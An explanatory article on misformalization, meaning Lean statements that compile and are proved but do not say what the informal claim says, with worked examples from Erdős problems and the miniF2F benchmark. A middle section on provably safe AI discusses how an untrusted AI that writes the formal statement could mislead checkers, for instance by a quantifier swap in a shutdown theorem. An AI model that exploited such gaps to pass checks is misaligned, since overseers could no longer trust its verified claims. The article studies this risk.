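# Misformalization: whether AI-written formal statements of alignment claims say what they appear to say

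## What does a proof assistant certify, and what does it leave unchecked?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, which has a grammar as strict as a programming language's, and the program either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long or intricate for referees to check with confidence, and engineers use them to prove that a piece of software never does certain things. Most of the recent work that combines proof assistants with AI uses Lean and its main library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, reports that Mathlib held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July of that year.

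Language models can now translate ordinary mathematical language into a formal language such as Lean. This is called autoformalization, and the translation can be wrong. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal claim it came from. Otherwise it is a misformalization, even if it has been proved. Lean can't detect a misformalization because the informal claim is not part of its input. In mathematics, proving the wrong theorem mostly wastes time. The stakes are higher in AI safety, where some researchers propose relying on powerful AI systems only as far as those systems can support their claims with machine-checked proofs.

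### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Here is the claim "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" in Lean:

```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces a natural number p, assumes that p is prime and greater than 2 (`hp` and `h` are just labels for these assumptions), and gives the conclusion after the last colon. The proof goes after `:=`.

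The meaning of that line depends on definitions made elsewhere. Mathlib defines `Odd p` to mean that p = 2m + 1 for some m, and it defines `Nat.Prime` too. If a user overrode these definitions, which Lean allows, the same line would express a different proposition. *Did you prove it?*, a Lean community checklist for people who announce Lean proofs, gives the example of a user who redefines the natural numbers or their arithmetic and then proves something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

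An axiom is a proposition that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three, including a version of the axiom of choice. Users can add others, including false ones. The word `sorry` in the example is a placeholder for a missing proof. It relies on the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to the Lean manual. Authors use `sorry` to write down a statement before proving it. An autoformalizer that translates only statements can put `sorry` where the proof would go.

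"It compiles" can mean two different things. For a statement that ends in `sorry`, it means that the statement typechecks: Lean could parse it, found every name in it, and found that the pieces fit together (for example, that a function of real numbers receives a real number). For a statement with a complete proof, it also means that Lean accepted the proof. Even then, the theorem can depend on an earlier lemma whose proof is a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A file also sometimes compiles because the build skips the part containing the proof, and the Lean community's checklist includes a question about this.

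Lean's kernel makes the final check on a proof. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on how it works, the kernel contains only the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. Few people write proofs at the kernel's level of detail. They call tactics, which are small programs that build proofs, or ask a language model to write the tactic calls. Either way, the kernel checks the fully detailed proof that results, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the soundness of the system, as the Lean manual explains. Likewise, the kernel should reject an invalid proof from a language model, even if the model is unreliable or adversarial. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a user can leave the search to an untrusted system.

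The whole chain of trust has four members:

informal claim → formal statement → proof → kernel

Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. Nothing in Lean checks whether the formal statement accurately expresses the informal claim.

Lean's official manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and describes increasingly strict checks of the proof. The first is the check mark that the editor shows next to a proved theorem. Next come the list of axioms the proof uses and then `lean4checker`, a tool that replays stored proofs through the kernel. The strictest is `comparator`, which the manual recommends when a proof's author may be trying to deceive, a case that includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. With `comparator`, a person first writes the theorem in a trusted file, as a reference statement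 that exists before anyone attempts the proof. The tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. According to the manual, users must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool's own code, the isolation, and the absence of human error or misleading presentation in the trusted file. Every check depends in some form on the formal statement being the right one.

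### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show how little a successful proof can mean with a theorem from first-year analysis. The informal claim is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. To attain a maximum is to have a point where the function is at least as large as it is anywhere else in the set. A faithful Lean version, call it A, looks like this, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every":

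```lean
theorem extreme_value (f : ℝ → ℝ) (K : Set ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Version B is the same without the assumption `K.Nonempty`. It typechecks, but it is false. The empty set is compact and any function is continuous on it, but the conclusion requires a point x in K, and the empty set has none. Yet B follows the English more closely than A does, because the English sentence doesn't contain the word "nonempty" either. Mathematicians supply the word from habit, and a translator that works phrase by phrase will leave it out.

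Version C keeps all the assumptions and swaps the two quantifiers in the last line:

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In A, a single x has to do at least as well as every y. In C, each y may have its own x, and nothing prevents x from being y itself. The inequality then becomes f(y) ≤ f(y), which holds for any function whatsoever, and the complete proof fits on one line:

```lean
fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
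```

This proof never uses compactness or continuity, so the conclusion of C also holds for f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where the function has no maximum because its values approach 1 without reaching it. The extreme value theorem has to exclude such cases, so C has none of the theorem's content.

The proof of C compiles and contains no `sorry`, `#print axioms` lists only the standard axioms, and `lean4checker` reports no errors. `comparator` also accepts the proof if someone wrote C in the trusted file. The theorem can even keep the name `extreme_value`, because Lean attaches no meaning to names. The Lean community points out that a user can also name a statement `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is not the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone who sees only the results of these checks therefore can't tell a proof of C from a proof of A.

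B is less dangerous in this respect because a prover will fail on it, which gives someone a reason to look, though the failure may also just suggest that the theorem is hard. Mohammad and Sheikh argue that errors like C are the most likely to occur in practice because they remain provable. I read this as a selection effect, since a pipeline that discards whatever its prover cannot prove will drop B and keep C, regardless of their initial proportions.

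A mathematician would catch the swap at a glance in a four-line statement, but the same slip is much harder to see in a statement that relies on twenty unfamiliar definitions. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all.

### Machine-checked answers from an AI nobody trusts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that people demand a proof of safety from a powerful AI system before acting on its recommendations. They argue that it does not matter to the check whether the system is inscrutable or misaligned (pursuing goals its designers did not intend), because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it.

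The attraction of a proof over a long record of tests comes from the logical form of a safety claim. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write the claim that a program P is safe as

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

that is, for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation of the safety rule. Each test settles one pair of x and s, and no finite list of tests settles them all. A proof can, usually by way of an invariant: a property that holds in every starting state of the program, that no single step destroys, and that rules out a violation. Those three facts together cover runs of any length.

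An older line of work tries to make AI safer by restricting what it can do, for example by building an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. One design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) restricts the oracle further, to choosing from a limited set of permissible answers. But *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that isolating a misaligned oracle gives little guarantee of safety. People still read its answers and act on them. Proofs look like a way around this problem, because people can ignore any answer that fails a mechanical check. The post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* suggests having a boxed oracle, one with almost no channels to the outside world, solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions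 a much stronger prover and can catch false claims with high probability.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, presents the most developed framework of this family, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not. The guarantee is relative to the world model. In proof-assistant terms, the world model and the specification are part of the formal statement, so the verifier takes them as given.

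How much safety these schemes provide depends a good deal on who writes the formal statement. If people fix the exact theorem in advance and the AI returns only a proof, which a checker reduces to "valid" or "invalid", the AI has very little room to mislead anyone. This arrangement is not very useful, though, because people rarely know in advance exactly which theorem about a safe design they need, and most of the work is finding the right definitions and the right claim. An AI that could also propose the design, the definitions and the theorem would help far more, but it would then control the part of the chain that the checker does not verify. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a proof's validity does not depend on its author's alignment, but whether the formal statement means what people intended can depend on it.

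The quantifier swap in version C can also occur in alignment claims. An engineer may want a single design that permits shutdown in every environment. If the quantifiers are swapped, the theorem establishes only that for each environment some design permits shutdown there, possibly a different design each time. Lean would accept a proof of that theorem, but the engineer still wouldn't know what to build. An AI could make this swap through an ordinary translation error, without any bad intentions.

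### Bugs in the kernel are a separate risk

Kang and Kim list four conditions under which an accepted proof of safety means that the deployed system is safe. The proof itself does not establish any of them. The verifier must be sound, so that it accepts only genuine proofs. The underlying theory must be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. The definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system.

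Misformalization is a fault in the definitions or the statement built from them. A kernel bug is a fault in the verifier, and it could let an invalid proof through even when the statement is faithful. Lean's release notes list one repaired kernel bug in version 4.32.1 (Lean, July 2026) and three more in version 4.34.0 (Lean, September 2026). AI systems helped to find them in both cases. Developers can fix a kernel bug for all users with one release, and a cautious user can recheck a proof with an independently written kernel. Neither remedy helps with version C, because it is a true theorem with a valid proof in any correct kernel.

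## In what ways can a formal statement miss the claim it was meant to capture?

Version B of the extreme value theorem is stronger than the theorem itself, and version C is weaker. In general, a formal statement can stand in four relations to the intended claim. It is equivalent to the claim if each implies the other, weaker if the claim implies it but not the other way round, stronger if it implies the claim but not the other way round, and incomparable if neither implies the other.

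In classical logic any two true statements imply each other, so a test based on implication alone would count A and C, which are both theorems, as equivalent. A more useful test is whether someone with a proof of the formal statement can derive the claim by a short argument, without proving the claim from scratch. No such argument leads from C to the extreme value theorem.

The relation determines what a result about the formal statement is worth:

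| Formal statement, compared with the claim | A proof of it | A disproof of it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | proves the claim | disproves the claim |
| Weaker | leaves the claim open | disproves the claim |
| Stronger | proves the claim | leaves the claim open |
| Incomparable | leaves the claim open | leaves the claim open |

A formal statement stronger than the claim does no harm once someone has proved it, because the proof also establishes the claim, but the statement may be false when the claim is true. The reverse holds for disproofs, since disproving a weaker statement also disproves the claim, while disproving a stronger one may not. This matters for open problems, because an AI prover can also settle those with a counterexample.

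Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that code that compiles may omit a hypothesis, change a domain, or strengthen or weaken the conclusion. Omitting a condition from a "for every" statement makes it stronger and so harder to prove. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2". Omitting a condition from a "there is" statement makes it weaker and easier to prove. Without "greater than a billion", "there is a prime greater than a billion" can be proved by naming the number 2.

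Equivalence does not settle every dispute about faithfulness either. One statement in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues concerns the map that sends x to the pair (x, 1). The Lean output asserts only that this map is injective. The map's type in Mathlib already includes the fact that it is a homomorphism (it respects multiplication), so the output doesn't assert this separately. Two of three human reviewers rejected the output and one accepted it, because they disagreed about whether a property included in the type counts as stated.

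### Errors that announce themselves and errors that stay silent

A formal statement that is too strong, like B, tends to attract attention when a prover fails to prove it. But if the claim is an open conjecture, nobody can prove the faithful version either, so people notice the error only if someone refutes the formal statement and the refutation looks suspicious.

Boris Alexeev describes such a case in *Formalization of Erdős problems*. Problem 56 on erdosproblems.com, Thomas Bloom's website of conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was refuted in 1994 by Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian, with a counterexample in which one parameter equals 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize their proof with Aristotle, a Lean prover made by the company Harmonic, it found a trivial counterexample with parameters like 2. The conjecture was missing a hypothesis that its source had left more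 or less implicit. The small size of the counterexample revealed the error, which a check of the truth value alone would have missed because the intended conjecture and the faulty version are both false.

When a formal statement is too weak, as C is, the only sign is a surprisingly easy proof. The extreme case is a vacuous statement, which is true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

The difference between statements that are too strong and too weak matters less when the problem is a question. Many open problems have the form "is it true that P?", and a solver may answer yes or no. If a mistake makes P too strong, the solver refutes it and answers no; if it makes P too weak, the solver proves it and answers yes. Lean accepts the proof in both cases, and the problem looks solved until someone rereads the statement.

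### Six types of error in one repository

The most detailed catalogue of such errors comes from a repository that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing it, the repository holds 7,559 Lean statements: 1,642 open research problems, 2,923 solved ones, and 2,994 supporting statements such as textbook results and small tests of definitions. Nearly half of them come from Bloom's collection of Erdős problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far.

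The paper sorts these by how much the person or program writing the Lean code contributed to the error. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, and the formalizer got it wrong. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but leaves out detail. At the source level, the text itself is not what its author intended. Within these levels there are six types:

| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Fixed cases |
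|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | The formalizer misses how Lean parses an expression | 9 (3.1%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer misses how Lean represents a type or an operation | 103 (35.4%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer alters or drops something in the text, such as a quantifier or a hypothesis | 140 (48.1%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 (7.9%) |
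| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 (5.2%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The text contains a genuine mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 errors (about 87%), even though reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution to the project. The figures don't separate AI errors from human ones, since people wrote the early statements by hand and most recent submissions involve AI tools. They also include only the errors that somebody noticed. The project finds many of its errors by running provers on its statements, which probably catches more of the errors that make a statement easy to prove or refute.

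An audit of 100 statements, sampled from everything in the repository's first tagged release that was not an open problem, found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Four of the 14 were unprovable as stated, three were weaker than the intended claim, and seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original. *Formal Conjectures* concludes that the effect on benchmark scores was minimal, which seems right, because proving a slightly different theorem of equal difficulty still demonstrates the prover's skill. The errors matter more to someone who needs the original theorem, because seven of the 14 could yield a valid proof of a different theorem with no sign that anything was wrong.

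### Translation errors

Nine of the fixed cases were syntactic. Erdős Problem 1054 defines a function f on the whole numbers and asks whether the limsup of f(n)/n is infinite, which means that the ratio rises above every bound again and again. In the first line below, a bracket closes too late. The second line is the correction:

```lean
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤
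```

The first line takes the limsup of a sequence of propositions, one for each n, that f(n)/n equals infinity. Lean accepts this because it ranks "false" below "true", so the limsup of propositions is true if infinitely many of them are true. Since f(n) is an ordinary whole number, the ratio is never infinite, and the answer to the faulty question is easily seen to be no. The real question is how large the ratio can grow.

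Semantic errors usually come from Lean conventions that simplify proofs but surprise readers. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. If someone represents an account balance as a natural number, "the balance after any withdrawal is at least zero" is provable for every account, even when the withdrawal exceeds the balance.

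Lean's functions must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder, called a junk value, where mathematicians would call the expression undefined. Dividing a real number by zero gives zero, and the inverse of a singular matrix (one that has no inverse) is the zero matrix. If a formalizer forgets to assume that a matrix A is invertible, the statement "A⁻¹ times A is the identity" is false for singular matrices, and a failed proof may expose the omission. The same omission can go unnoticed in "every entry of A⁻¹ is less than 1", because the zero matrix satisfies that statement.

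In one of the repository's several subtler cases, a file defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. No polynomial meets this definition, because in Mathlib a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. A theorem that begins "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" is then vacuous, and one that asserts such a polynomial exists is false, so whether the error is noticeable depends on where a theorem uses the definition. The corrected definition applies the condition only to coefficients up to the degree.

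Another file defined groups of polynomial growth, in which the number of elements within n steps of the identity is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The definition also required this for n = 0, where the bound is zero whenever d is positive. The identity counts as one element, so no positive exponent could work. A third file, for Erdős Problem 274, needed pieces that together cover a group and used Mathlib's notion of a partition. For subgroups, that notion requires that the pieces generate the group, and a few small subgroups can do that while leaving most of its elements uncovered.

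Lean may determine the type of the numbers in an equation only after processing both sides, so the type can depend on the answer a solver fills in. If a problem asks for the value of 1 / 2 * 2 and leaves the right side blank, Lean accepts both the natural number 0, because 1 / 2 rounds down to 0 among the natural numbers, and the rational number 1. The repository now fixes the type of the answer in advance. It also gives each benchmark release a frozen version of Lean and Mathlib, in part because a library update can change what a statement means without changing its text.

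In misrepresentation, the largest group, the formalizer writes down a different claim from the one intended, and understanding the mistake requires no knowledge of Lean's peculiarities. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 480 assumed m ≠ 0 where it should have assumed n ≠ 0, and Alexeev reports that Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on both this slip and a junk value. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for every k of at least 4 and every r of at least 1, there is a graph with a certain property. The Lean version declared the set of vertices earlier in the file, outside the quantifiers, so one fixed vertex set had to work for every k and r. This reverses the quantifier swap in version C and makes the statement too strong.

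Alexeev expects low-level slips like these to become less frequent as mathematicians get used to Lean, until they are about as common as in other programming languages. He thinks they are more common now partly because nobody runs a Lean statement and sees a wrong result, as a programmer can with Python code. Still, he found misformalization more frequent than he had expected and considers it a big issue.

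### Gaps in the informal text

A translator can also follow the text exactly and still produce a misformalization. Problem 58 on Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. The question is whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B must be composite rather than prime. The original Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime, and the statement is false. Green's readers know that the question is about sufficiently large N, and the corrected version includes that condition.

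An unstated convention can be hard to tell from a faulty report. The website's text of Erdős Problem 128 had "subgraph" where the problem needs "induced subgraph", one that keeps every edge between its vertices. Without the word "induced" the problem is trivial, so *Formal Conjectures* classifies the case as an implicit convention. But Erdős's 1993 paper included the word, which would make the omission a reporting error.

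Problem 918 is a clearer reporting error. The problem is to find a certain infinite graph in which every subgraph of a given infinite size needs at most ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number. A 1968 paper includes the words "at most", but a 1969 paper dropped them, so every such subgraph had to need exactly ℵ₀ colours. No graph can satisfy that, because one can choose a subgraph with no edges, which needs only one colour. Restricting the problem to induced subgraphs rules out this argument, but AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution to that version too.

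### When Erdős's problems were themselves at fault

When the text itself misstates what its author meant, comparing it with the Lean code won't reveal the error, because the two agree. Someone has to work out what the author meant. Erdős, for example, sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom determined the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Problem 728 is the only one of the 291 cases classed in the repository as a mathematical error. In the original version, ε and C are given positive numbers, and the task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n. If ε is less than 1, there is a trivial solution with b = n and a large. Then a + b − n equals a, and a! n! divides n! a!. The corrected version requires ε to be small and adds an upper bound, so that a + b exceeds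 n by an amount between two multiples of log n.

An AI system later solved Problem 728 in its reconstructed form. Terence Tao called the case unusual because Erdős had misformulated the problem and the website's community had to reconstruct what he meant. Tao later added that the methods in an earlier paper by Carl Pomerance also solve it. The condition missing from 728 was part of a "there is" statement, so omitting it made the problem easier. In Green's problem, the omission made a "for every" statement false.

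Problem 978 took several attempts to repair. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients that does not factor into smaller ones. The website originally asked whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime's (k − 2)-th power divides f(n). In March 2026 the Lean version on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* page required the degree to be greater than 2 and ruled out polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k − 1)-th power of some fixed prime.

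That version is absurd when the degree k is 3. Then k − 2 = 1, and a 1-power-free number is one that no prime divides, so it must be 1 or −1. But f(n) = n³ + 2 is at least 2 for every natural number n, so the answer to the question is no.

By May 2026 the statement on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* page required a degree greater than 3 that is not a power of two, and a positive leading coefficient. It still had a counterexample, in degree 5:

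f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8

A product of five consecutive integers is a multiple of 120, so 2³ = 8 divides every value of f, and none of them is 3-power-free. The polynomial is irreducible, because modulo 5 it becomes x⁵ − x + 3, which is irreducible. It also meets the other conditions; in particular, no prime's fourth power divides f(0) = 8. The May version excluded a fixed fourth-power divisor when it needed to exclude a fixed cube divisor.

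The wording that *Formal Conjectures* reports as the outcome does exclude it, by requiring that for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). But the repaired wording also excludes every degree that is a power of two, so the general question no longer covers n⁴ + 2, an example that belongs to the same problem. The May file keeps that example as a separate statement.

### Two missing pieces in Problem 124

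Problem 124 is better known, because in November 2025 Aristotle appeared to have solved it without help. The problem starts with some whole numbers, all at least 3, as bases. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d must be at least 1, as it is for the bases 3, 4 and 7, where 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is then a sum of one number for each base, where each number is itself a sum of distinct powers of its base.

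Alexeev had started Aristotle on several open problems on a Friday night and woke up to an email announcing a solution. The news soon reached the Lean community's chat forum, in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, replied within the hour that before everyone got excited, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the Lean statement was correct. Bloom then explained that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and the proof settled the easier one.

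Two accounts of what went wrong seem to contradict each other. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not need. According to Tao, Erdős stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them, and without that hypothesis the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

Both can be right, because they concern different steps between Erdős's idea and the Lean code. The extra hypothesis made the Lean statement weaker than the text it was translating. That is normally the dangerous direction, but the proof never used the hypothesis, so it also proves the theorem without it. Erdős's omission made the later text differ from the conjecture he had published with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li in 1996, and no proof of the later text could correct that.

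The repaired Lean file, shown on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* page, contains both versions. In the 1996 version, the sums may use only powers with exponent at least k, for some fixed k ≥ 1, which excludes the number 1, the zeroth power of every base. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. The 1997 version allows the number 1 for every base and drops the condition on common factors.

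Dropping the condition on common factors cannot have made the problem easier, since the statement then covers more sets of bases. The extra powers must have made it easier by giving a solver more sums to choose from. Neither version is stronger than the other. For bases without a common factor, the 1996 version implies the 1997 one, but the 1997 version also covers bases that share a factor, which the 1996 version excludes.

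It is unclear whether Erdős meant to pose the easier problem. Bloom suggested that he may have known the easy solution and written the problem down wrongly. But Bloom also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention that solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. The repaired file credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the 1997 version and lists the 1996 conjecture separately. That conjecture still appeared to be open when Alexeev wrote his account.

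## How many statements in miniF2F and later benchmarks were wrong?

The miniF2F benchmark, the best-known collection of formalized competition problems, also contained many misformalizations, even though competition problems ought to be easier to formalize than research problems. They are short, use school mathematics, and have had thousands of careful readers. Research problems are hard to formalize partly because few people know exactly what the statement should say.

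In 2021, Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu introduced miniF2F, a set of 488 problems split evenly into a test set and a validation set. The problems come from textbooks and from contests such as the AMC and AIME (two American competitions) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each problem appears in English and in a formal language. People who build provers report how many of the formal statements their system can prove, so a prover's score doesn't depend on the English. People who build autoformalizers start from the English and report how many translations are right.

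Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the English and Lean versions of all 488 problems and found discrepancies in more than half. Sixteen of the Lean statements, 13 of them in the test set, could not be proved. They corrected over 300 Lean statements and released two new versions of the benchmark. For v2s ("simplified"), they corrected the English and made the Lean code match it, with the answer given in both. For v2c ("competition"), they restored the original wording of the IMO and AMC problems, so a solver has to find the answer, or choose among the options, before proving it.

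### Three corrected problems

Problem 6 of the 2003 AMC 12B says that the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, and asks which of five numbers is a possible first term. The answer is −2√3/3, which equals −2/√3. The original Lean statement was:

```lean
theorem amc12b_2003_p6 (a r : ℝ) (u : ℕ → ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ k, u k = a * r ^ k)
    (h₁ : u 1 = 2)
    (h₂ : u 3 = 6) :
    u 0 = 2 / Real.sqrt 3 ∨ u 0 = -(2 / Real.sqrt 3)
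```

The first line introduces two real numbers and a sequence u. The assumption `h₀` makes the sequence geometric, with first term a and ratio r. The sequence is indexed from 0, so `h₁` and `h₂` correctly fix the second and fourth terms. The last line, where ∨ means "or", concludes that the first term is 2/√3 or −2/√3. This is true, because ar = 2 and ar³ = 6 give r² = 3.

But the contest problem is to find a *possible* first term, so its answer is the claim that there is a geometric sequence with these two terms that starts at −2√3/3. The Lean statement is instead that every geometric sequence with these two terms starts at one of two values, which would hold vacuously if no such sequence existed. Neither statement implies the other. In v2s the auditors changed the English problem to showing that the first term is one of the two values. In v2c they changed the Lean code to five "there is"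 statements joined by "or", one for each option.

When the auditors gave the v2c wording to three AI systems, only OpenAI's o4-mini translated it correctly. The Kimina autoformalizer wrote that the first term of any such sequence must be one of the listed options, which is false because 2√3/3 is also a possible first term and is not listed.

The next example, from the 2000 AMC 12, lost half of its content. It asks for the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC, where A, M and C are nonnegative integers that add up to 12. The original Lean version was:

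```lean
theorem amc12_2000_p12 (a m c : ℕ) (h₀ : a + m + c = 12) :
    a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 112
```

The variables and the assumption are right, but the conclusion is only that the expression never exceeds 112. A maximum must also be reached, as 112 is when all three numbers are 4. The theorem would still be provable with 1,000 in place of 112, so proving it doesn't show that 112 is the maximum. The v2c statement defines the set of all possible values and uses Mathlib's `IsGreatest`, which requires 112 to be both in the set and an upper bound for it.

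The third statement was unprovable, and nothing in its text looks wrong:

```lean
theorem algebra_5778 (r : ℝ)
    (h₀ : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778
```

In the English version, the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, and the task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. If x is the cube root of r, then x + 1/x = 3, so r + 1/r = x³ + 1/x³ = 3³ − 3·3 = 18. Repeating the step gives r³ + 1/r³ = 18³ − 3·18 = 5778.

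The trouble comes from negative r. At school, the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib defines real powers to fit the complex numbers, so a negative number raised to the power 1/3 is half the cube root of its absolute value, and −8 gives 1. If r is −(3 + √5)³, roughly −143.6, Mathlib's value of r^(1/3) is (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618, and its reciprocal is about 0.382. These add up to exactly 3, so the assumption holds, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative. The auditors proved in Lean that a negative counterexample exists. Their repair defines the school version of the root, and Kimina-Prover, a prover from the same project as the autoformalizer, could then prove the theorem.

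### How serious were the errors?

The "more than half" figure includes milder cases than these. Ospanov and colleagues class 81 of the original Lean statements as excessively simplified and another 88 as simplified. With the 16 unprovable ones, that makes 185 problems, or 38% of the benchmark, if the groups don't overlap.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The original Lean version of a 1990 AIME problem assumed that three denominators in an equation are not zero. The auditors deleted these assumptions because the English doesn't state them, and they list the problem as simplified. But anyone who writes 1/y assumes that y is not zero, so the original was arguably the more natural translation. The corrected version also makes the prover deal with Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0, which no contestant would consider.

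Another problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original formal statement used four real numbers for the points' coordinates, with equations placing both points on the curve and the line, and concluded that the distance is √10. The auditors called this excessively simplified and replaced it with a statement about sets of points in the plane. The original was easier to prove because someone had already turned the geometry into algebra, but its meaning was not very different, and a short argument leads from the old theorem to the new one.

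A narrower definition of error gives a lower count. *ReForm* (2025), a paper about an autoformalizer of the same name, reports that expert annotators found semantic errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written formal statements, or about 80 problems. This figure is probably more relevant to someone who wants to rely on a theorem, because the larger figures also reflect whether a problem kept its contest difficulty.

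The corrected versions can also contain mismatches between the English and the Lean, even though the auditors supply a Lean proof for every problem. In the paper's printed v2c version of a 2021 AMC problem, the English options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5, while the Lean options are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The theorem is still true because the correct answer, 2, is on both lists.

The v2c form of a 1997 IMO problem has a more important weakness. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x, and the Lean version leaves a blank for the set of solutions:

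```lean
abbrev imo_1997_p5_solution : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry
theorem imo_1997_p5 (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 1 ≤ x ∧ 1 ≤ y) :
    x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x ↔ (x, y) ∈ imo_1997_p5_solution
```

The intended answer is the three pairs (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3). But a solver could fill the blank with "the set of all pairs for which x^(y²) = y^x". The theorem would then be that a pair satisfies the equation exactly when it satisfies the equation. Lean would accept a one-line proof of that, so somebody still has to read the answer to check that it doesn't just restate the problem.

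### From the English problem to a checked proof

Ospanov and colleagues also measured how often an AI pipeline solves the problem it was given rather than a different one. An autoformalizer read each English problem and had up to 128 attempts to state it in Lean. A prover then had up to 32 attempts at a proof. The researchers compared the proved theorem with the original problem. They tried two autoformalizers, Herald and Kimina, with five provers.

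They scored the results in two ways. Under the first rule, any proof that compiled earned full credit. Under the second, which they call the Olympiad setting, a proof of an excessively simplified version earned nothing, though a merely simplified one still counted. These are the results for the Kimina autoformalizer with the prover Goedel-V2-7B, with the number of problems out of 244 worked out from the percentages:

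| Test set | Any compiled proof counts | Excessively simplified versions score nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% (189) | 49.2% (120) |
| v2s | 74.2% (181) | 69.7% (170) |
| v2c | 65.6% (160) | 61.5% (150) |

Lean accepted proofs for 189 problems in the original test set, but 69 of these, more than a third, no longer counted as solved once someone compared the formal theorem with the problem.

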